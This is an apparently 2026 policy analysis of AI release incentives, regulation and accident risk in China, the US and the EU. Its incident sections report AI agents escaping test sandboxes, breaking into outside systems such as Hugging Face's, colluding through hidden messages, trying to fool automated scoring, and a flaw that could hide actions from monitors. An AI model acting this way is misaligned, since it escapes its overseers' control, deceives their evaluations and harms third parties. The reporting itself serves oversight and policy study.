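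- Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs in robotics and industry, Fortune (2026) reports.
- Hefei planned to let developers test agents in healthcare, manufacturing and city services, according to Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*.

China's national vulnerability database warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw were a security risk. Authorities reportedly told government agencies and state-owned companies not to install it on work devices, according to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*, but the central government had no unified policy. An official in eastern China told Nikkei Asia that her city was preparing OpenClaw policies even though the province had little AI industry. She said officials had to talk about AI constantly or they might "appear to lag behind".

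This supports Drexel and Kelley's point about haste, but central officials were urging caution while the districts hurried. Cheng thinks the districts were starting to compete over how many agents were running and how much computing power they used. An official who wants more agents running has a reason to play down a security warning. Chinese companies soon released versions that ran on Chinese models, which should address many of Beijing's worries about data going abroad. But switching to a Chinese model does not by itself stop an outsider from hijacking the agent with hidden instructions.

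Some offices took more care. Shenzhen Government Online describes an agent nicknamed "Government Lobster" that runs inside the government's external network, behind its existing cloud security. Most of the subsidies were only drafts. An agent that deletes someone's email is not a catastrophe, but the same rush would be much more dangerous if cities were installing agents to run their water supply.

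### AI in the army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI to help command forces, plan operations and guide weapons, which it calls "intelligentized warfare". Remler cites procurement records showing that the PLA is adopting more models, especially from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that some units have begun using them for intelligence work. Seventy percent of the suppliers that won AI contracts in 2023 and 2024 didn't report state ownership. Beihang University, a military research partner, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms.

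Language models aren't yet ready to control most weapons. The models need too much energy to run on a missile's onboard computer, and a remote server may respond too slowly for a fast-moving weapon. Jamming and damaged sensors make the models less reliable, and commanders would have to connect them to old software and learn when to trust them. Remler considers these problems solvable, and smaller models should ease the hardware limits.

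China is not alone in using such models for war. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help choose targets in Iran in 2026. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The agreement is useful, but it doesn't let either country inspect the other's command systems. It also doesn't stop AI from interpreting the warnings that a human commander relies on.

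China's political system could affect the risk most through how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) handles failures. The PLA can repair an unreliable warning system only if officers report the false alarms. If officers hide bad news, as civilian officials did during the SARS outbreak, senior commanders could trust a system that their juniors know is faulty. This is an inference from civilian disasters, and outsiders have very little evidence of how PLA officers report problems with AI.

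### A party that wants control

The party's intolerance of rivals may also make a catastrophe less likely, because a party that wants to control everything has an obvious reason to fear an AI system that ignores orders. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, the official demand for "controllable" AI vaguely meant in the 2010s that the state should control the technology. Since the early 2020s, Chinese documents have also explicitly discussed humans losing control. A government advisory committee called in 2021 for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi endorsed the phrase two years later.

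Beijing can also act on such fears. A company that defied the Cyberspace Administration would risk losing its home market. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the government could use legal or other means to stop companies from publishing weights.

But Graham Webster also argues that the party's fear may not make it cautious about open models. People in China must pass several identity checks to get online and reach a large audience, and the authorities monitor what they do. The models have some political restrictions built in, and running the best ones at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. Officials are therefore probably confident that dissidents couldn't use an open model to threaten the party. If Webster is right, Beijing could feel secure about a model that would help a criminal in Brazil attack a hospital. He thinks a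 cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change its mind.

### Practical uses or superintelligence?

Another reason for optimism is that China seems less interested than the United States in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a podcast with Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, contrasts American interest in superintelligence with China's focus on efficient, widely used applications. According to Asia Society, Chinese developers at the July 2026 conference described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "smart enough to do human work" and as one long-term goal among several.

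Remler thinks people exaggerate this difference. DeepSeek's founder presents his company as a research laboratory devoted to AGI, and Remler says Moonshot and Z.ai have a similar vision. Both accounts can be true, since the state may mostly want better factories and hospitals while some of the companies aim for AGI.

A focus on practical uses would probably reduce the risk from an attempt to build AI that rapidly improves itself. It does less to prevent misuse, because a model built for ordinary programming can also find software flaws. It also puts more AI agents in hospitals, factories and government offices, where even a fairly limited system could do serious damage.

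### Advisers who worry about catastrophe

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) writes that senior scientists in China often have more influence on policy than their American counterparts, while company executives have less. Several of the most influential Chinese scientists have warned of catastrophe. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, helped write a 2023 paper that warned of large-scale loss of life and even human extinction. Gao Wen, who has briefed the party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of self-improving AI, though in 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility.

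Some of this concern reached party policy in July 2024, when a major meeting of party leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. The official text lists AI safety alongside food safety, drug safety and biosecurity, so Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public, not just chatbot content. But policy advisers also often repeat the party's saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

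The leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues found that its members include Tsinghua University, government-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. One of those groups, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little previous connection with AI and may be there to represent industry's interests.

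Singer and colleagues think that the association's experts appear genuinely worried, but that the government supports the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The association gives those experts more standing in Beijing but no power over companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the members, has the skills to test frontier models, but Asia Society notes that there is little public evidence it can legally demand access to a company's model before release.

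Kelley suggested in 2023 that official Chinese interest in AI standards might be "all for show". This seems unlikely to be true of the scientists, because *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. The state press has also printed opposing opinions. In January 2026 China Daily carried an article dismissing "AI doomers" (China Daily, 2026), and in February it carried one that favoured slowing down over developing superintelligence recklessly. The scientists seem sincere and the debate is real, but that doesn't show that the scientists would win against officials who want faster growth.

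### What Xi said in July 2026

Xi gave his most detailed public speech on AI on 17 July 2026, at the conference in Shanghai. He encouraged open-source AI, and his next main point was that AI must be "secure and controllable". He asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and near the end called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Nine days earlier he had warned that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026).

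Webster argues that foreign observers should read the line about open source together with the demand for control. Some of them treated the line as a promise to keep publishing models whatever the danger, but the Chinese government insists on both development and security, knows that they can conflict, and hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) goes a little further and concludes that Beijing puts stability ahead of near-term gains.

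It is less clear what Xi meant by "loss of control". In Chinese policy the phrase can refer to humans losing control of AI, the state losing control of the technology or operators losing control of an industrial process. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said this was Xi's first known warning about loss of control specifically for AI, but she doubted it proved that Chinese leaders worry about the same technical dangers as foreign safety researchers. One Asia Society contributor called Xi's safety comments groundbreaking, while another heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant controlling information.

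Sheehan also warns against reading too much into "emergency response". China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content, though it also covered cybersecurity and tampering with models. But even a vague phrase from Xi can have practical effects, because an official who wants tougher tests or a scientist who wants money for safety research can now quote him.

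### Are the precedents a fair sample?

Drexel and Kelley chose cases that ended badly and left out hurried projects that went well, so their cases can't show how often such projects fail in China. To measure the effect of the political system, one would need to compare the share of hurried projects that ended in disaster in China with the share elsewhere. Nobody has done this for AI, and it would be hard even for older technologies.

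China has operated nuclear power stations since 1991 with no publicly known accident on the scale of Chernobyl, which is awkward for an argument that starts with that disaster. Democracies have had industrial disasters too, such as the Bhopal gas leak in India and the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. The examples that Drexel and Kelley use to show the dangers of automated systems and cyberattacks come from outside China: the 2010 "flash crash" on American markets, drug researchers who used AI to design 40,000 potential chemical weapons, and Russia's NotPetya cyberattack.

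The gene-editing case only partly supports Drexel and Kelley's argument. They say that He Jiankui received praise at first and that the government turned against him because of international outrage. But Zhai (2019) reports that 122 Chinese scientists condemned him on the day of his announcement, and that hundreds more followed within days. Regulators also opened an investigation. He Jiankui had worked in secret, so the case shows that Chinese oversight failed to stop one scientist, but it is poor evidence that China's scientific community approved of his work.

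SARS and COVID-19 are much stronger evidence when taken together, because they show that the system failed to learn. After SARS, the government spent $850 million on public health measures meant to prevent another cover-up, yet when COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan, officials again delayed sharing vital information. However, most of the precedents show officials making an accident worse once it had begun, so they are weaker evidence of how often accidents begin.

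The Great Leap Forward is different because the central government's own policy caused much of the disaster. Local officials who obey a mistaken order from Beijing can spread the error across the country. AI Plus carries a much milder version of this risk if many cities install similar systems before anyone has found their flaws.

### Does central power help before an accident?

Central power should help most when leaders know what is happening. Suppose an AI agent is copying itself between computers, and the damage doubles every d days. If it takes t₁ days for leaders to learn of the problem and another t₂ days to stop it, the damage is proportional to

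2^((t₁ + t₂)/d)

How much Beijing's power helps depends heavily on whether local officials tell it the truth. Suppose Chinese officials hide a problem for ten days and Beijing then stops it in one, while another government learns of the same problem after three days but spends five arguing with companies and courts before it is stopped. If the damage doubles every three days, it will be twice as great in China. If Chinese officials had reported the problem after two days, the damage would be less than a third of that in the other country.

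To prevent an accident, somebody has to recognise which models are dangerous, and China's content checks aren't designed to do that. Webster infers from the release of Kimi K3 and other models that Beijing didn't consider their risks unacceptable. Eight days after his article appeared, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking, and officials apparently didn't obstruct the release. The export controls proposed in October suggest that Beijing's view may be changing, but they were still a draft in early December.

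After an accident, Beijing could quickly shut down a chatbot or an agent service in China and order Chinese cloud companies to stop running an open model, but it would have no such power over copies abroad.

### Would anyone abroad find out?

Foreigners learned of Chernobyl partly because radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear power station two days after the accident. Many AI accidents would leave no comparable trace. A model could escape a company's sandbox and damage a few internal systems without anyone outside China noticing.

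Incidents with foreign victims would be harder to hide, since those victims could examine their own computers. Foreign researchers can also test open-weight models. Outsiders are most likely to miss accidents inside companies and the army, because they can't examine the systems involved. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to officials within hours, but the public may not see those reports.

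Chinese companies disclose some problems with their AI systems. The ROME team and DeepSeek, for example, both described their own agents' misconduct. But no one died in these cases, the researchers could present them as scientific findings, and no senior official had much to lose. A hospital employee who wanted to reveal that an AI system had killed patients would take a greater risk, especially since Kelley says that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protection.

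The Chinese press discusses catastrophic AI risk. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland media items about four Western essays. It found urgent and credible summaries, but the coverage often avoided discussing party control and competition with the United States. Chinese readers can therefore learn why scientists fear superintelligence, but they may hear much less about officials who ignore warnings.

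Secrecy also makes counts of known accidents misleading. Suppose half of serious AI incidents in the United States become public, but only a tenth of those in China do. If five American incidents and one Chinese incident were known, a reasonable estimate would be about ten in each country.

### Evidence that would separate the two cases

| What to watch | Would support "more likely" | Would support "less likely" |
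|---|---|---|
| A serious AI accident in China | The news comes from leaks or foreign victims, and officials punish the people who spoke | Officials explain it publicly within weeks and punish anyone who hid it |
| A model with dangerous biological skills | Beijing lets its developer publish the weights | Beijing delays publication because of test results |
| The Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar groups | They can only advise | At least one has a legal right to test models before release |
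| Local subsidies for agents | Districts keep rewarding use despite security warnings | Leaders who ignore warnings lose money or promotions |
| Emergency plans for AI | Drills mainly cover harmful content | Drills cover runaway agents, cyberattacks and biological misuse |

China's handling of a serious AI accident would be the most informative test of its political system, but such an accident could do great harm. Legal powers for testers would provide useful evidence much earlier, but only if officials used them against a company Beijing wanted to succeed. The absence of any publicly blocked release is harder to interpret. Beijing could quietly tell a company to keep a model private, and people abroad might then wrongly conclude that it had done nothing.

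## What pushes developers in the United States and Europe to release or hold back?

The leading American developers have far more revenue at stake in each release than Chinese developers do, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive law on what they must show before a release. American developers still held back several models in 2026, mostly after their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. European law is stricter, but it mainly binds non-European companies, because Mistral is the only European developer near the frontier.

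### What an early release is worth

Anthropic's incentives are unusually easy to see because it had to describe them to investors. On 26 October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and acknowledged there that it must keep releasing more capable models to attract customers and grow. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. By comparison, Z.ai's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $105 million.

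Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $269.4 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and it owes most of that however much computing power it uses. Few of its customers have made a similar commitment. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude, so many of them can easily switch to a better model. Because its costs are fixed and its customers can leave, the company has a strong reason not to fall behind, even for a few months.

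Some evidence suggests that falling behind competitors costs developers revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. He considers that disappointing by the company's standards and partly blames unpopular models and competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Stricter safeguards can cost money too. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. On the figures above, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of these customers may have broken commercial terms rather than done anything dangerous, but the company still earns less if it catches them sooner.

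A company raising money has an obvious reason to show investors that it is ahead. On 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. Anthropic and some existing shareholders had sold a record $81.3 billion of stock, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also raising money, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had put off its own listing until 2027. The timing of the release could still be a coincidence.

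### What must an American developer show first?

The US federal government mostly asks developers to cooperate rather than ordering them to. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which agencies seek access to advanced models a month before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for access 90 days before release. PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump delayed signing that draft after objections from industry figures, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version.

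A month is long enough for cyber tests but too short for a serious trial of whether a model helps untrained people with laboratory work. On 29 September the White House and leading AI companies agreed on further safety measures, known as the White House accord, but these are also voluntary. Voluntary promises are weakest when a rival is about to release a better model, which is also when a developer is most likely to cut testing short.

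Some US states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The company writes the framework itself, and the law doesn't say how dangerous a model must be before the company has to stop. But a company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

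The Trump administration has tried to limit such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous".

Utah's experience suggests that the White House objects even to fairly mild rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican there, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 a White House office told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed to pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

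Congress may eventually require more. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would also add audits for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their successors.

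Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and some Republicans also support compulsory rules for frontier models. But the president can veto a bill, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) described the states as still acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

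The FRONTIER Act's threshold is also a problem for anyone worried about Chinese models. It is five times the size of the largest Chinese training run that Epoch AI had estimated by October, so the bill would not have covered Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

### Who can stop an American release?

In most cases, only the company can decide whether to release a model or hold it back. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so other shareholders can't force them to release a model early. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that is supposed to protect the company's mission, can appoint most of the board, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

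This arrangement shields the founders from other investors but not from their own financial interests. They own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Founders that rich may care little about another billion dollars but a great deal about beating OpenAI.

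The US government has more power over AI developers than its preference for voluntary measures suggests. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic under existing law to get a licence before exporting Mythos and Fable. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information covering the safety and security of its products. The Indian Express notes that the investigation could lead to changes in how the company tests or releases models. But the commission doesn't approve models in advance, so it is more likely to act after something has gone wrong.

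The US government has also punished a company for holding back. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full appeals court to hear the case.

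Moonshot could hardly take the People's Liberation Army to court in this way, which is a real difference between the two systems. But American developers watching the case would learn that they can lose customers and spend years in litigation if they refuse the government.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented accident so far happened inside OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model it never intended to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also exploited one other outside service.

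In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives a detailed account of what its staff knew beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity during a hacking test | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
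| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal server | Took the server offline and closed the weaknesses it knew of |
| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Staff detected suspicious activity and traced it to the agents | Contained it, told Hugging Face and announced it publicly |

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The staff's decision on 27 June to let a hacking test continue is especially worrying, because they had correctly linked the alarm to the test.

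OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

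METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR also admits considering whether a critical report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this influenced some editing decisions. Its report is still much better evidence than a company's word alone, but METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed.

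This accident happened during a test meant to make models safer, so a rule that applied only to models about to go on sale would not have prevented it.

### Other incidents

Four of Anthropic's models also entered real systems without permission during hacking exercises, according to its prospectus. The exercises lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the models reached at least three outside organisations. One early model gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information. The company says an outside supplier's test environment had internet access by mistake. Its investigators found no sign that the models had deliberately evaded oversight or worked together.

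If that is right, the case is less alarming than OpenAI's, because the agents used access that people had left open. But Anthropic's own staff reached this conclusion, and the company was about to sell shares.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. The figure could include minor incidents, so the agents didn't necessarily break into all of these organisations. OpenAI reached the figure through a broad search of past activity that it began after July, and many of the incidents might have remained unknown if the Hugging Face case hadn't forced the company to look. American and Chinese companies that have never done such a search can't be sure that their record is any better.

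### What an accident costs the developer

Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend t more months on safety before releasing a model. Waiting is worth it for the company if

q × L > r × t

where q is how much the wait reduces the chance of an accident, L is what the accident would cost the company and r is the profit it loses for each month of delay. As an invented example, let a month's delay cost $1 billion and an accident cost the company $50 billion. The company should wait if that month cuts the chance of an accident by more than 2 percentage points. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage in total, society would want the company to wait for a reduction of just 0.1 points. Between 0.1 and 2 points, a company that thinks only of its own money releases the model and leaves everyone else with most of the risk.

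Insurance could narrow this gap, because insurers charge careless customers more. But Anthropic warns investors that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A bankrupt company can't pay for the damage either.

The accidents of 2026 were much smaller, and investors seem to have forgiven them. Four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could still seek money at a valuation above $1 trillion. Anthropic told buyers that its technology might endanger humanity, yet sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it first proposed. The main consequences were lost time, investigations and some bad publicity.

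High valuations give these companies more to lose. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, roughly 30 times Z.ai's valuation in July. A disaster that wiped out both companies would cost Anthropic's owners far more, so they have a stronger financial reason to avoid one. That gives them a reason to hold back only if they believe that the disaster could happen and that waiting would make it less likely.

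### Models that American companies held back

Developers did hold back, though mostly for short periods. Fortune reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners but added about 150 organisations in June. OpenAI also restricts who can use the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

After its agents' break-ins, Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and the riskier kinds of training. It separately delayed the start of training for a new model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft.

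OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. METR and Redwood Research later disclosed further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

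In late September OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. About seven weeks later the company released GPT-6.2 instead.

### Why did they hold back?

The law probably explains little of this restraint. No federal statute required OpenAI to pause its training or cancel a release. California's law may have helped a little, because it penalizes companies that break their published frameworks. The companies may also have hoped that visible caution would head off stricter rules.

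Commercial pressure from customers explains OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 quite well. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. A bank would refuse to buy an agent with those faults even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk. Commercial pressure therefore favours safety when the customer would be the victim. It is a much weaker incentive when a model does what its user wants but harms somebody else, for example by helping to design a pathogen.

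Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is better evidence of concern about harm. It came before the summer's break-ins and presumably reduced the company's revenue. The restriction also impressed customers and governments, so the gain in reputation may have made up for part of the lost revenue. Reputation matters more to Anthropic than to most companies because it has built its brand on safety.

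Staff influence is the hardest to measure. Anthropic told investors that people inside the company share the concern about catastrophic risks. A developer that depends on a few thousand sought-after researchers can't completely ignore their views, but no public account shows that employees forced any of the pauses.

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. But on the day its shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

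He also points to the business plan. Anthropic expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of building better ones, and believes it will lose to its rivals if it can't get its own systems to do this. It warns in the same prospectus that its models already do much of its research, including safety research, and that it may become harder to measure whether they are behaving as intended. So the company feels pressure to use its newest models heavily, months before any customer sees them, on the work where a hidden fault would be most dangerous.

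### Europe's law and Europe's developer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025 developers of new models have had to document them, summarise their training data and have a policy on copyright. They have heavier duties if a model could pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. They must then:

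- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering

Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California and the FRONTIER Act, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs exceed it. European law could therefore require dangerous-capability testing of a Chinese model that Chinese law allows to be released without it.

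Under the Act, a developer tests its own model and can release it without waiting for approval. The European Commission can investigate, demand changes, order a model off the market and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, compared with California's $1 million. But these powers only took effect on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will use them against a major American company, especially if the US government objects. An order to withdraw a model also does little once people have downloaded the weights.

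Mistral's incentives are closer to Moonshot's than to Anthropic's. Like the Chinese start-ups, it uses free weights to win users from the leaders, and it can also appeal to European companies and governments that don't want to depend on the United States or China. Its low grade in the AI Safety Index reflects how little safety testing it has published. The AI Act could improve this faster than customers will. For a company with €300 million in sales, the €15 million figure would apply, and a fine of that size would equal 5 percent of its annual revenue.

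### Britain and everyone else

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute probably knows more about the hacking skills of frontier models than any other government body outside the United States, but developers give it access before release voluntarily. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an accident at the company could start in Britain. But it belongs to the American company Alphabet, and its incentives to deploy models are largely the same as those of its American rivals.

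Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have companies or institutes that train their own general-purpose models. None has been close enough to the frontier to be a likely first source of a catastrophe. They could become more important if their developers build on published Chinese or American weights, because those developers would start with someone else's capabilities but might not have comparable safety staff.

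### Four questions, three answers

The answers below are as of early December 2026.

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does early release bring? | Users, publicity and cloud customers, though little direct revenue for most start-ups | Billions of dollars in sales, and investors' confidence | For Mistral, users and customers who want independence from foreign suppliers |
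| What must a developer show first? | For a public chatbot at home, mostly acceptable political and social content | Under California's law, a framework and a report that the company writes itself | For the most powerful models, its own tests and measures against large-scale harm |
| Who can stop it? | The company, or Beijing if it sees the danger | Mainly the company, though Washington can restrict exports | The company, or the Commission, usually after release |
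| What does an accident cost it? | Possibly its home market, with less chance that the public finds out | Delays, investigations and lawsuits, but so far little lost investment | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, in theory |

Neither China, Europe nor the United States requires an independent body to confirm that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse before its developer releases it. China has officials who could enforce such a rule, and European law comes closest to providing a basis for one, but most of the companies it would need to cover are in the United States.

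### Are American firms the likelier first source?

People who make this claim point out that American firms usually reach a dangerous capability first. An American model can therefore cause a new kind of disaster several months before a Chinese one can. The break-ins of 2026 seem to support this, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered real organisations' systems, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 only looked up an answer online.

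A short lead counts for less than it seems, though. Suppose American models cause a catastrophe at a constant rate of a per month once they are dangerously capable. Chinese models reach the same level L months later and then cause one at a rate of c. If one of the two eventually causes a catastrophe, the chance that the American models do so first is

P = 1 − e^(−aL) + e^(−aL) × a/(a + c)

With a lag of six months and an invented rate of 1 percent a month for each country, P is about 53 percent. Keeping the American rate at 1 percent and raising the Chinese rate to 3 percent lowers P to 29 percent. But if both rates are much higher, at 20 percent a month for American models and 60 percent for Chinese ones, P is 77 percent, because the disaster will probably have happened before the Chinese models arrive.

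So the claim depends on how quickly a new capability leads to harm, which differs between routes to catastrophe. It is convincing for loss of control, which could happen within days of a company first running a model, as the July break-in nearly illustrates. A careful Chinese developer six months behind would have few chances to cause a loss of control first, and even a careless one might not.

Misuse usually takes longer, because someone who intends harm has to get access to the model, learn to use it and obtain materials. During that time an American company can ban suspicious customers, but bans stop helping once a Chinese company, Mistral or Meta releases a downloadable model of similar ability. For biological weapons in particular, the first downloadable model capable enough to help make them may therefore be more dangerous than the first model with that ability.

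The record of incidents is not enough to compare the risk from American and Chinese developers. American companies have reported more break-ins, but they also had more capable agents, ran large reviews of past activity and, in OpenAI's case, gave outsiders access. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions and sandboxes. A Chinese developer with a weaker model and a badly secured sandbox could still have the first serious accident, particularly if it ignored a warning like the one OpenAI received on 27 June.

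## Does rivalry between China and the United States raise the risk from both?

Rivalry probably raises the risk from both countries, because a developer or government that fears losing has less reason to wait for safety work. The size of the increase depends on how much the trailing side minds losing, and there is only weak evidence that China's leaders see AI as a race with a single winner. By early December 2026 the two governments had started talking about AI accidents, but they had announced nothing that would make developers in either country more careful.

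### A model of the race

In the best-known model of this problem, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

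A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by D. The follower can win only if its safety is more than D below the leader's. It has two options:

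- Let the leader win. The follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety.
- Cut just enough corners to win. The expected payoff is then about s − D.

Cutting corners pays if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. A leader that is more careful than D/e will therefore lose the race, and the most safety it can afford is

s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1

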